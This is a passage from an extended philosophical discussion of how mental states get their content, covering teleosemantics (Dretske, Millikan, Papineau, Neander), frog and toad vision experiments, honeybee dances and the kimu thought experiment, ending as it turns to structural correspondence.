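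Lamp-posts in fog cause T because they share the look through which trees cause T. The lamp-post link and the tree link both depend on that look, and neither depends directly on the other, as Cummins's three changes showed. So this physical explanation doesn't show why the lamp-post link would depend on the tree link rather than the reverse.

Fodor might reply that he doesn't have to give an explanation. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes him as inclined to treat as "bedrock" the claim that the world contains properties and lawful relations between them. On this view, facts about what would happen if a link broke follow from relations between laws, so puzzles about imagined situations don't show that those relations are unreal. Fodor can add that he set out to state a sufficient condition for content without using words like "means" or "about", and has done so.

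Cummins replies with a comparison to caloric, the stuff that supposedly makes things hot. Suppose someone asks what caloric is and is told that it is whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lighted stove. This answer isn't circular, but it doesn't explain what caloric is.

Fodor seems entitled to leave the details of Ana's brain to neuroscientists, just as a geologist can say what a mountain is without knowing what pushed it up. But it is hard to accept that the dependence has no explanation at all, because laws about what triggers a particular pattern of firing in human brains are not plausibly basic facts about the universe. Fodor himself held that the properties in the special sciences need an intelligible explanation of how physical things can have them, and the dependence needs one too. If the only explanation anyone can give starts from the fact that T means "tree", then the dependence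 isn't what makes T about trees, though it may be a reliable sign of what T is about.

An explanation that doesn't mention meaning may still be possible. Oaks give Ana shelter and lamp-posts don't, so acting on T could gradually weaken her response to lamp-posts and preserve her response to oaks. This would help explain why T's link to trees is more basic than its link to lamp-posts. But it would then be simpler to base T's content directly on the consequences of acting on T, as Dretske later did.

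## Can evolution and learning fix what a state is about?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain a state's content partly by the consequences of acting on it, such as whether Ana finds shelter. On these theories, T has a biological or learned function, and a mistake is one way T can fail to perform it. The theories therefore need to explain functions without referring to what anybody thinks or intends.

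### What a heart is for

Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only pumping is their function. The etiological account of function, which the philosopher Larry Wright helped to start in 1973, explains this difference by the history of hearts. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), David Papineau says roughly that A is for doing B if A is here now because some past selection process favoured things that did B. Hearts exist today because animals whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants, and the noise played no part in this.

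Karen Neander gave a more exact definition for physiology in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes. The function of an organ is to do whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the animal's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. (Inclusive fitness is, roughly, success in passing on genes, whether through offspring or through other relatives.)

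This definition leaves room for failure because it concerns what earlier organs did. A baby may be born with a heart so malformed that it can't pump. The heart still belongs to a type that spread because it pumped blood, so pumping is still its function. Robert Cummins defends a rival account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to the working of the whole system. Defenders of the etiological account object that a heart that contributes nothing would then have no function, and so couldn't be malfunctioning.

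A trait also needn't succeed often to have a function. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet their function is to fertilise eggs. Similarly, an animal's alarm call can be wrong most of the time and still have the function of warning of eagles, because the call was useful only when there was an eagle.

Saying that a heart is *supposed* to pump only reports a fact about history. Such norms are descriptive, in the sense that no claim about what ought to happen follows from them alone, so they don't conflict with David Hume's warning against deriving what ought to be from what is. A tapeworm's hooks, for example, are for gripping a host's gut, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help them do so. Likewise, if T is supposed to occur only when there is a tree, Ana has no duty to get trees right, but there is a standard that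 T can fall short of. Naturalists need only such a standard to explain error.

The relevant history can be recent. A penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, though its distant ancestors flew. Papineau and Dretske also count learning as a kind of selection. If Ana keeps relying on T because acting on it has brought her rewards, T can have a function that none of her ancestors' brain states had. But on this view, an exact copy of Ana that came together by chance would have no functions and therefore no thoughts, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

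### Dretske's magnetic bacteria

Dretske later used "indicating" to mean carrying information, and a state can't indicate what isn't so. To allow for error, he proposed in 1986 that a representation is about what it has the *function* of indicating. T could then have the function of indicating trees and fail to perform it in the fog, just as a heart can fail to pump.

Dretske tested the idea on bacteria that live in water and can't survive in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (Frankel, 1981) explains that the field lines slope, so a bacterium following them swims down towards the mud, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. This looks like what Dretske wanted, "nature's way of making a mistake".

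However, Dretske saw that we can describe the magnets' function in two ways. If they are for indicating where the oxygen-free mud is, the bar magnet caused an error. If they are for indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly, and the bacteria died because the field was misleading. The history of selection doesn't support one description over the other, because the magnets indicated the mud *by* indicating the field, and selection favoured both together. This is the distality problem again, with the magnetic field in place of Ana's retinal pattern.

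A second sense wouldn't help, because if the bacteria could also find the mud by sensing dim light, the function of their inner state could be to indicate "this magnetic direction or dim light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Ana can always learn another sign of a tree, so the list of signs keeps changing while T's function stays the same. Dretske concluded that T's function can't be to indicate the signs on the list.

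Philosophers still disagree about whether this works. At any moment Ana has learned only a limited number of signs, so a critic can say that T is for indicating those signs until she learns another. The requirement also excludes innate states, as Dretske's earlier learning period did, yet a newborn animal that flinches at a shadow seems able to make a mistake. By 1988 Dretske seems to have stopped requiring learning for all content, but he still thought that the kind of content that explains behaviour depends on it.

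Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails. One difficulty is that an alarm still indicates a predator only if it makes it certain that a predator is present. Natural selection can favour an alarm that is usually false, but it would be strange if the alarm had the function of showing with certainty that a predator is present when none of its ancestors ever did.

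### Millikan's producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from what happens after a representation occurs. She holds that every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and that natural selection or learning must have fitted the two to work together. The producer and consumer may be separate animals or parts of one animal, such as Ana's visual system and the systems that guide her walking.

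One of Millikan's examples is the beaver, which slaps its tail on the water when it senses danger. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the beavers that hear it and dive are the consumers. To find what a splash means, we first ask what the diving response is for, which is presumably escaping danger. Then we look at the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive and so helped the response spread. Danger was nearby on those occasions, and when it wasn't, diving only wasted energy. So for the response to serve its purpose in the way that explains why it exists, splashes have to occur when danger is near. Millikan calls this a Normal condition, with a capital N because it needn't be usual or average.

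The last step is to find the mapping rule, which connects different splashes with different dangers and so gives each splash its content. A splash at one place and time corresponds to danger at that place and time. If a harmless falling branch startles a beaver into slapping its tail, the splash still means that there is danger here now, so it is false. Harmless branches don't become part of the content, however often they cause splashes, because diving away from them hasn't helped beavers survive.

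Beavers also needed oxygen and gravity to escape, but a splash doesn't mean there is oxygen. Several interpreters of Millikan reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal. Oxygen is there whether or not a beaver has just slapped its tail, whereas danger usually isn't.

Honeybees use a more complex rule. After finding food, a bee returns to the hive and dances on the comb, running forward while shaking its abdomen and then circling back to repeat the run. On a vertical comb, the angle between the run and straight up matches the horizontal angle between the food and the sun, as seen from the hive. A run pointing 90 degrees clockwise from straight up means the food is 90 degrees clockwise from the sun.

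The length of the run in seconds gives the distance. Kohl and Rutschmann (2021), in *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions*, trained bees to visit feeders at nine distances along a straight forest road and timed the dances of 56 of them. The average run lasted 0.41 seconds when the feeder was 100 metres away and 2.20 seconds when it was 1.7 kilometres away. The increase wasn't steady. Up to about one kilometre, each further kilometre would have added about 1.4 seconds, but beyond that only about 0.7. One of the models that fit these data well was

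duration = 0.29 + 1.43 × distance, up to 1.03 km;

duration = 1.08 + 0.67 × distance, beyond 1.03 km.

By this rule, a one-second run means food about 500 metres away, and a two-second run means food about 1.4 kilometres away. Doubling the duration nearly triples the distance, so a mapping rule needn't be a simple proportion. The rule's slope also differs between honeybee subspecies, which is no problem for Millikan provided that the dancers and followers in one hive share a rule.

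Her theory also requires that the followers use the dance, and experiments support this. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, caught bees leaving the hive after following a dance and put them into a short tunnel. The tunnel pointed either towards the food or 30 degrees to one side. When they came out, the bees turned and, on average, headed for where the food should have been. Individual bees varied widely, and some were more than 90 degrees off. So the dance seems to give an approximate location, which may be enough if the bees can search when they get there.

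Menzel's *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023) describes another experiment, in which researchers took bees that had followed a dance about food 388 metres from the hive and released them at five sites away from the hive. The bees first flew a course based on the dance, though it varied a good deal from site to site, and then searched towards the real location of the food. If they had treated the dance only as an instruction to fly a certain distance in a certain direction, they would have had no reason to search there. This fits Millikan's view that the dance is about where the food is, although she also thinks that some simple signals describe and instruct at once.

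Bees judge distance by how much the scenery moves past their eyes, so Hadjitofi and colleagues lined their tunnels with a random black and white pattern. After flying about six metres past such a pattern, a bee dances as if it had flown several hundred. The dance probably indicates the amount of visual motion most reliably, and if that is what the dance is about, the bee has made no mistake. On Millikan's theory, the dance is false, because followers have benefited from knowing how much scenery moved past another bee only when it led them to food.

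The same reasoning applies to the bacteria. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the magnets help the bacterium by taking it away from oxygen-rich water. The direction of the magnetic field is otherwise no use to it. Similarly, a retinal pattern doesn't keep the rain off Ana. This gives Millikan a principled reason to say that T is about something out in the world and not about P. Theories based on causes and probabilities struggled to provide such a reason.

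A bee may also dance about a patch of flowers that no bee has danced about before, at an angle and for a duration that no bee has ever used. Millikan notes in *A Bet With Peacocke* (2021) that many people are surprised that something entirely new can have a biological function. In her view, the new dance gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, whose own function is to make dances that fit the rule. She explains in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that such an item may be unable to perform its function if the mechanism was working in abnormal conditions. The dance after the patterned tunnel, for example, can't lead other bees to the food.

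### Papineau's desires and beliefs

Beavers and bees respond to their signals in fairly fixed ways, but what Ana does when she sees a tree depends on what she wants. She may walk towards it in the rain and away from it in a thunderstorm. Papineau's theory is about creatures like Ana, who have both beliefs and desires.

He builds on the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1927 suggestion that a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that actions based on it satisfy the desires behind them. If Ana wants to get to an oak and a belief leads her to walk north, that belief is true if there is an oak to the north.

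On its own, this idea explains what beliefs are about only by assuming what desires are about. Papineau compares it to a single equation with two unknowns. Suppose we reinterpret Ana's beliefs and desires so that all those we took to be about oaks are about lamp-posts, and vice versa. On this reading, she wants to get to a lamp-post and believes there is one to the north. If that belief is true, walking north will still satisfy her desire, so the reinterpretation passes the test as well as the original.

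Papineau therefore starts with desires and explains them by their functions. A desire is for whatever result led selection to favour it, or to favour our ability to form desires of that type. If Ana has a state because it got her out of the rain, it is a desire for shelter. Beliefs have no particular results of their own, because the same belief can lead to different actions. Their function is to help satisfy whichever desires are active, so selection favours them "at one remove", as he puts it.

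His 2016 version also covers simpler animals. Suppose a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to a representation R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B achieves E.

Critics of this account of desires object that some desires have no suitable history. Someone may want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia, though nobody's ancestors gained anything from doing that. Other people want to die, or want sunny weather, which their desire can't bring about. Papineau can reply that desires are made of concepts. Once some basic desires and beliefs have content, their parts have content too, and people can combine these parts into new desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reply promising only if someone works it out in detail. The reply depends heavily on how concepts combine, which nobody has yet explained in terms of selection.

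Each desire also has a chain of effects. Ana's desire for water makes her drink, which gets water into her blood, which helps her to survive and reproduce. Selection favoured all of these effects, so it doesn't by itself settle which one the desire is for. Papineau replies that the content is the desire's *specific* function, an idea he takes from Neander. The heart helps to supply the body with oxygen, but its own part is to pump, and it has done that even if the lungs fail and no oxygen arrives. Similarly, the desire for water has done its part once Ana has drunk, even if her stomach then malfunctions.

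One suggestion that avoids appealing to functions is that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. But eating salted peanuts can make people want more of them, and failing to reach some grapes can make people stop wanting them. Another suggestion is that a desire is for whatever makes us more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it. Papineau objects that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop without coming to want visits to the shop for their own sake. This objection is weaker, because he may still be more likely to go to the shop when he next wants chocolate.

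A single true belief rarely guarantees success. Ana reaches the oak only if she is also right about where she is and whether the gate is open. We can't add "provided that her other beliefs are true", because truth is what we are trying to explain. Papineau proposes to solve for the truth conditions of all her beliefs at once, as with simultaneous equations. Each belief gets the truth condition that best explains success across the many combinations of beliefs in which it occurs.

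False beliefs can also lead to success. Justine Kingsbury imagines taking an umbrella because of a false belief that it will rain, and staying dry when a water pipe bursts. Papineau replies to a similar case that the desire served its purpose, but the belief didn't serve its own, which was to fit behaviour to the weather. Some beliefs may even be useful because they are false. Suppose evolution has disposed people to believe before a battle that they won't be hurt, since this stops them from flinching. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, to make people fight and, like other beliefs, to help satisfy their desires, and that its content depends on the second. He describes Cuthbert Coward, who wants above all to stay unscathed. If Cuthbert joins the battle because he believes he is safe, the belief has made him fight, but he will get what he wants only if it is true.

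Kingsbury's opposite case is harder to answer. Someone tied to a railway track as a train approaches may have only true beliefs and still be unable to escape. Even in ordinary cases, success depends on things we have no beliefs about, such as gravity staying the same. So true beliefs don't strictly guarantee success. If we include everything needed to guarantee success in what a belief is about, Ana's belief that there is an oak to the north will also be about gravity.

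### A squirrel and a hawk

To compare the three theories, imagine a squirrel whose visual system produces a state, Q, whenever the squirrel sees a dark upright shape. When a hawk appears, the squirrel runs to the nearest thing that has produced Q, climbs it and hides on the far side. The whole routine is innate, and we can suppose for now that Q has no other use. The squirrel's ancestors used the same routine in a forest where nearly all dark upright shapes were tree trunks, but this squirrel lives in a town park.

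On Dretske's 1986 theory, we can't say whether Q is for indicating trunks or dark upright shapes, because the squirrel's ancestors detected trunks by detecting the shapes. On Millikan's theory, Q means that there is something the squirrel can climb and hide behind, because the presence of such a thing explains its ancestors' escapes. On Papineau's, Q represents whatever ensures that running there puts the squirrel out of the hawk's reach. The table shows when Q would be true on each reading.

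| What the squirrel runs to | Dretske, if Q means "upright shape" | Dretske, if Q means "trunk" | Millikan | Papineau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oak | True | True | True | True |
| A steel lamp-post, too smooth to climb | True | False | False | False |
| A wooden telegraph pole that it can climb | True | False | True | True |
| An oak with a second hawk behind it | True | True | True | False |

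The lamp-post is the case teleosemantics handles best. It causes Q just as an oak does, but Millikan and Papineau can both explain why Q is then false. Dretske can explain this only if he can rule out the first reading, and he can't do that by appealing to learning, because the routine is innate.

The telegraph pole is a harder case for anyone who hoped Q would turn out to be about trees. Being alive and having roots made no difference to whether a trunk hid a squirrel from a hawk. Millikan could insist that trees did save the ancestors, but the explanation seems to depend on the trees being climbable and wide enough to hide behind.

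Millikan and Papineau treat the second hawk differently. The absence of another hawk was also necessary for the ancestors' escapes, but it isn't specific to Q, since there is usually no second hawk whether or not Q occurs. Millikan can therefore say that Q was true and the squirrel was unlucky. Papineau's condition has to *ensure* success, and here running to the oak fails. He could attribute the failure to a different state, if the squirrel has one that represents where the hawks are. If it has none, he must either accept that Q was false or weaken "ensure", in which case he needs another way to decide which conditions count.

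Papineau has also changed his mind about whether such a squirrel represents anything. In *Is Representation Rife?*, he called it moot whether we should speak of representation in simple systems without beliefs and desires, but his 2016 theory applies to them. Millikan never required beliefs or desires for representation.

Suppose the squirrel also relies on Q to find acorns and nesting sites. A telegraph pole will save it from the hawk but won't provide acorns. Papineau suggests that when a visual state guides many kinds of behaviour, its content is the condition that serves all their ends, and a tree serves them better than a climbable pole does. Ana uses T in still more ways. A good plastic oak will keep the rain off her as well as a real one, but it won't drop acorns or grow new leaves in spring.

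## Does a frog see a fly, food or a small dark moving thing?

Ana uses T in many ways, which makes it easier to say that T is about trees. A frog that sees a fly does little except snap at it, and it snaps just as readily at an air-gun pellet. Philosophers who agree that the frog's brain state has a biological function still disagree about whether the state is about flies, food or small dark moving things, and therefore about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

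### Recording from frogs and toads

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) report in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while the frog faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere about 36 centimetres across. They used a magnet behind the hemisphere to move small objects over its inner surface.

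They found four groups of fibres, which responded to sustained contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. A fibre for convex shapes responded when an object up to about three degrees wide, a little more than a thumb at arm's length, moved through the area the fibre covered. The straight edge of a larger dark object had no effect. If the area was seven degrees across, the fibre didn't respond to an eight-degree square that entered edge first, but responded well when the square entered corner first. They also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fibre didn't respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the fibre didn't respond.

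These fibres responded to any small object that moved in the right way, whether or not it was a bug, though Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". The frogs stayed still throughout, so the recordings don't show which fibres make a frog snap.

Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments with common toads came closer to connecting cells with behaviour. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) started with a black square, 2.5 millimetres on each side, and stretched it in steps to ten times its length. They moved the stripes either along their length, like a worm, or across it, which they called "antiworm-like". They measured how often each of 20 toads turned towards each stripe, and compared the averages with the firing rates of 89 cells in paralysed toads.

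The toads preferred the worm-like stripes. The table shows how closely each class of cell followed the toads' behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation. The optic tectum is a visual centre in the midbrain.

| Class of cell | Location | Cells | Match for antiworm-like stripes | Match for worm-like stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
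| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Thalamic-pretectal region | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the T5(2) cells matched the toads' behaviour equally well for both kinds of stripe. Each figure compares curves based on just five stripe lengths, so the small gap between R2 and T5(2) may not mean much. Ewert and colleagues called the T5(2) cells selective, but they found no cell that responded to only one shape. They also corrected a 1976 review, which had wrongly said they found a close match for T5(1) cells too.

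*Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) describes the circuit behind this selectivity. T5(2) cells are excited by T5(1) cells, which are sensitive to worm-like stripes, and inhibited by TH3 cells, which are sensitive to antiworm-like stripes. Ewert's *Neural correlates of key stimulus and releasing mechanism* argues that the amphibian brain pools signals from the retina in different combinations instead of receiving them through separate channels. If so, no single kind of fibre in the optic nerve is the frog's bug detector. We can use F for whatever brain state results from this processing and triggers the snap.

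### Fodor's frog and Neander's antelopes

Jerry Fodor's objection to teleosemantics uses an unrealistic case in which every fly near the frog is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, because the same snaps did both. We can say that F is for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things, and the history of selection doesn't favour either description. If F's content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us, and teleosemantics isn't naturalistic.

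Selection can distinguish between some things that always occur together, such as a heart's pumping and its noise, because the noise made no difference to the animal's success. In the frog's case, both properties made a difference. The frog wouldn't have snapped at the fly if the fly hadn't been small, dark and moving, and it would have gained nothing if the fly hadn't been food.

Karen Neander raised a separate problem, which remains even if the properties often occur separately. In her example, a change in haemoglobin spreads through a population of antelopes because it increases their uptake of oxygen, which lets them move to higher ground and find richer pasture, so they are healthier and have more young. Selection favoured the change because it did all of these things, so all of them seem to be its function. Similarly, the frog's visual system responded to small dark moving things, which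 helped the frog to catch them, and eating them helped it to survive and reproduce.

Contents near the start of this chain, such as "small, dark and moving", are called low, and those further along, such as "food", are called high. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) reports Manolo Martínez's observation about what we gain from each. Suppose F occurs 100 times, a small dark moving thing is present 98 of those times, and 70 of those things are food. If F means "small, dark and moving", it is true 98% of the time, but only 71% of the true cases offer a chance of a meal. If F means "food", it is true only 70% of the time, but every true case offers that chance. The low content makes F more reliable, the high content makes its truth more valuable, and selection depended on both.

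The history does rule out some contents. F isn't about pellets, because swallowing pellets never helped the frog's ancestors. "Fly or pellet" is harder to exclude, since every fly that fed an ancestor was also a fly or a pellet. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, replies that distinguishing natural properties from artificial combinations like this is a general problem in philosophy, not one specific to theories of content. That seems fair, but it means teleosemantics needs such a distinction, much as Rupert's theory did.

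### Five answers

The table compares five answers, assuming that the frog's ancestors ate only flies. For each answer, it shows whether F would be true if the frog snapped at a pellet, at a small, dark, edible beetle, or at a large, pale worm. The worm is also edible, but the frog snaps at it only because of brain damage.

| What F is about | Defender | Main reason | Pellet | Beetle | Pale worm |
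|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Food explains why snapping helped | False | True | True |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | The visual system responds to these features | True | True | False |
| Small, dark, moving food | Agar | All of these properties contributed to selection | False | True | False |
| A fly | Martínez, Artiga | Being a fly explains why the other properties go together | False | False | False |
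| No single thing | Bergman | Selection supports several contents | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

Millikan holds that the frog's representation, F, means food, because she emphasises the systems that use a representation. Snapping is for getting food, and a dark colour or a retinal image doesn't feed a frog. Critics object that the frog's ancestors also needed the fly to be free of disease and no crow to be standing nearby, so F should mean something absurdly specific. Millikan replies that F could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to signs of disease or crows, and that it receives no such signs. Martínez disputes this. A small dark speck is a sign of food in the weak sense that it makes food more probable. It also makes healthy food more probable, so it seems to be a sign of that too.

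Nicholas Agar's answer avoids choosing between the look of the fly and its food value. But if every property that helped the frog's ancestors is part of the content, F also means "not poisonous" and "good for the frog's fitness". Artiga objects that no scientist attributes contents like this.

Martínez suggested in 2013 that we ask why the properties occur together. On one account of natural kinds, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, and flies are a kind in this sense. Selection could favour the frog's response only because small dark moving things kept being nutritious, which they did because they were flies. So Martínez concludes that F is about flies. Artiga objects that this account doesn't exclude the pattern of light on the frog's retina, which is also linked with the other properties. And some things that animals represent, such as redness, may not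 be clusters of this kind.

Artiga's own theory, like Millikan's, starts with the conditions that explain why the system using the state succeeds. It then picks the one that best explains why the others occur together. Suppose a dragonfly eats only mosquitoes, and the candidates are "mosquito", "small", "winged" and "nutritious". Being a mosquito explains the other three properties, but being small doesn't explain why something has wings or is good to eat. So the dragonfly's state is about mosquitoes. Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and no single one of these kinds explains the other properties in all their prey. Artiga accepts that the content is then a disjunction, which "bug" roughly captures.

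The squirrel's state Q would now be about trees, because being a tree explains why the dark upright shapes in its ancestors' forest were also climbable and wide enough to hide behind. This result is attractive, but the theory also makes the frog's state F about flies, even though the frog's eyes can't detect whether something is a fly and a beetle would feed it just as well. Artiga argues that "fly" makes sense of the frog's whole pattern of behaviour, including what it notices, can catch and can digest. That may be a good reason to describe the frog this way, but it is less clear that it determines what F is about.

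Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, thinks we should stop looking for a single answer. Each candidate gives a standard that F can meet or fail, and the history of selection supports all of them. When the frog snaps at a pellet, F meets the standard of occurring with something small, dark and moving, but not the standard of occurring with food. Bergman accepts that correctness then becomes a matter of degree, and that being correct may not be the same as being true.

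If F has several contents, the history of selection still limits what they can be. In 2021 Bergman answered the worry that F might as well mean anything by comparing it with a vague word like "bald", which we can use well although its limits are unsettled. By 2024 Bergman had concluded that the two are probably different phenomena, but the limits set by selection don't depend on the comparison. Artiga worries instead that many unconscious states in human brains would also lack a determinate content, which seems to conflict with cognitive science.

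### Neander's response functions

Neander's theory starts from what a sensory system has the function of responding to. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. Suppose red things cause a visual system to go into a certain state, and selection favoured the system partly because it responded this way. The system then has the function of producing that state in response to red, and the state represents red.

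On its own, this idea doesn't solve the distality problem, because selection also favoured responding to the light that red things reflect. Neander therefore adds another clause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a state R in a sensory system represents C, and not a nearer cause N, if

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to N, this was because responding to N was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

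(Neander also requires a kind of similarity between representations and what they represent.)

The frog's visual system responds to patterns on the retina as a means of responding to things in front of the frog, not the reverse, so F is about the thing in front of the frog. By the same reasoning, a visual state of Ana's would be about the visible features of a tree rather than the retinal pattern P, even though the state correlates more closely with P.

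The first clause stops us from continuing along the chain, even though the frog presumably responded to small dark moving things as a means of getting food. Food value has no effect on the frog's eyes, so selection can't have favoured a visual system for responding to it. For the same reason, the theory doesn't imply that F is about healthy flies with no crow nearby.

If the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, it can still be wrong. Frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch all sorts of things that don't fit that description, including an experimenter's hand and their own limbs. But on this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet makes no mistake. Neander thinks this is the right result, because the frog's visual system is working as it should. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but she attributes this to learning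 and inference, whereas the frog's response is presumably innate.

Critics have concentrated on the second clause. Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga doubt that it is consistent with Neander's basic idea. Peter Schulte thinks it is consistent but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases, and arguably in some real ones, such as smell. He has proposed a modified version. Others object to the requirement that a property must help to cause a state in order to be part of its content. E. J. Green argues that, under this requirement, a state that seems to represent an object moving from one place to another would instead represent something at the first place and then something at the second. Todd Ganson points out that we see how far away things are partly by using cues that are correlated with distance but not caused by it.

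Neander's main argument for low contents is that they fit the way scientists explain vision. Red earthworms taste bad to toads, but they make T5(2) cells fire and toads try to catch them. We can explain this by describing how the circuit processes the worm's shape and movement, without mentioning whether it is prey. Collier agrees, but argues that scientists also want to know why toads have such a circuit. Collier's answer is that things with this shape and movement are prey often enough. Similarly, when someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we say the person expects rain, because that makes the behaviour appropriate. Collier concludes that the toad's state has both contents, and that each helps explain something different.

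### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to show that a theory like Millikan's can imply that an animal has thoughts about something it knows nothing about. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu who climb the hill don't get eaten.

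On Millikan's theory, B means that a place is free of snorf, because the absence of snorf explains why climbing helped the kimu. On Neander's theory, B means "red", because selection favoured a mechanism that responds to red and not to snorf. Pietroski thinks B obviously means "red". Today's kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them.

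Millikan accepts that B represents the absence of snorf, and replies that a state needn't represent the property that causes it. She thinks a tortoise can represent food even though it can't see that a plant is nutritious. Price adds that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than a desire to see red. But people climb hills to see the sunrise, so a desire to see red seems to be a good enough reason.

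Millikan's theory also implies that the kimu will walk towards the red flag, though it counts B as false when they do, so the flag doesn't settle the matter. Pietroski's verdict is still more plausible, because nothing the kimu do is adjusted to snorf. They enjoy the red, and would enjoy it just as much if snorf had never existed. The frog's case is less clear, since it swallows and digests what it catches. The kimu therefore count against using past benefits alone to determine content, but they don't show that F can't be about food.

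### What evidence could decide?

More recordings of the same kind probably won't settle whether F is about food. The activity of T5(2) cells closely matches the toad's behaviour, but that behaviour depends on shape and movement, so we would expect the same correlations whether the cells represent prey or worm-like things. All sides can agree on which features trigger the snap and why snapping helped. They disagree about whether content should reflect what an animal can tell apart or explain what it does.

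Evidence can help more with the distality problem. Ewert and colleagues note that toads respond to the real size of their prey, whereas the firing of cells in paralysed toads depends on the object's apparent size. A small worm nearby and a large one further off can make equally large images on the retina. If a toad treats them differently, the state that guides its behaviour is more likely to be about the worm than about the image. T5(2) cells may therefore represent something closer to the retina than that state does. When Ewert and colleagues wrote, nobody had data on how the toad's brain converts apparent size into real size.

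Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark moving things that follow the pop of an air gun, because swallowing pellets is unpleasant. If F meant "small, dark and moving", the frog would now be failing to notice things that F is about, so we would have to say that it had become worse at representing its surroundings. It seems better to say that F was about food or flies all along and that the frog has become better at recognising them. Schulte raises the possibility that F's content changes as its triggers change. According to Bergman, real frogs show only rudimentary habituation and can't learn new ways to tell prey from other things. Ewert and colleagues mention that learning can affect which objects toads turn towards, so toads at least may be somewhat more flexible than the frog in the philosophical example.

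### Are thoughts about trees indeterminate too?

Bergman argues that human beliefs needn't share the frog's indeterminacy, because of how they interact with other states. Ana can keep learning new signs of a tree, so it is hard to identify T's content with the signs, as Dretske also argued. Ana also uses T in so many ways that no single action can fix its content. The best candidate for that content is then a condition that helps with whatever she is trying to do. As with Papineau's suggestion about the squirrel, this favours the view that T is about trees.

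Bergman admits that this argument is "somewhat impressionistic", and it doesn't show that every use of T will favour trees over all the alternatives. But it gives good reason to expect Ana's thoughts to be far less indeterminate than the frog's F. The argument doesn't apply to the earlier stages of her vision. A cell in her visual system that responds to upright edges may have only a few triggers and a few effects, much like F, so its content could be indeterminate even if T is about trees.

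## Can likeness return as matching structure?

The similarity that Neander requires is perhaps a match between the relations among brain states and the relations among things in the world. A paper map matches the countryside in this way. If one dot is closer to a second dot than to a third, the same is true of the villages they stand for, even though the map has no hills or mud on it. Requiring similarity may look like a step backwards because a pattern of firing isn't green, tall or woody, but matching relations wouldn't require it to be.

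O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, distinguishes first-order resemblance, in which two things share a property such as a colour, from second-order resemblance, in which relations among one group of things match relations among another. The two relations can be quite different. Distance on a map matches distance on the ground, but the colours on a weather map match temperatures. Philosophers also call this kind of match a structural correspondence. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it for a relation V among vehicles and a relation H among things in the world. The two correspond if some mapping f assigns a thing to each vehicle so that, for every pair of vehicles,

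V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

Suppose some cells in Ana's visual system fire 10, 20 or 40 times a second when she looks at trees that are 5, 10 or 20 metres tall. Let V be "is faster than" and H be "is taller than", and let f map each rate to the tree that produces it. A faster rate always goes with a taller tree, so the rates correspond to the trees even though the rates themselves have no height.

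### Why a match is so easy to find

There are six ways to pair the three rates with the three trees. The table lists them and shows how "is faster than" ranks the trees under each pairing.

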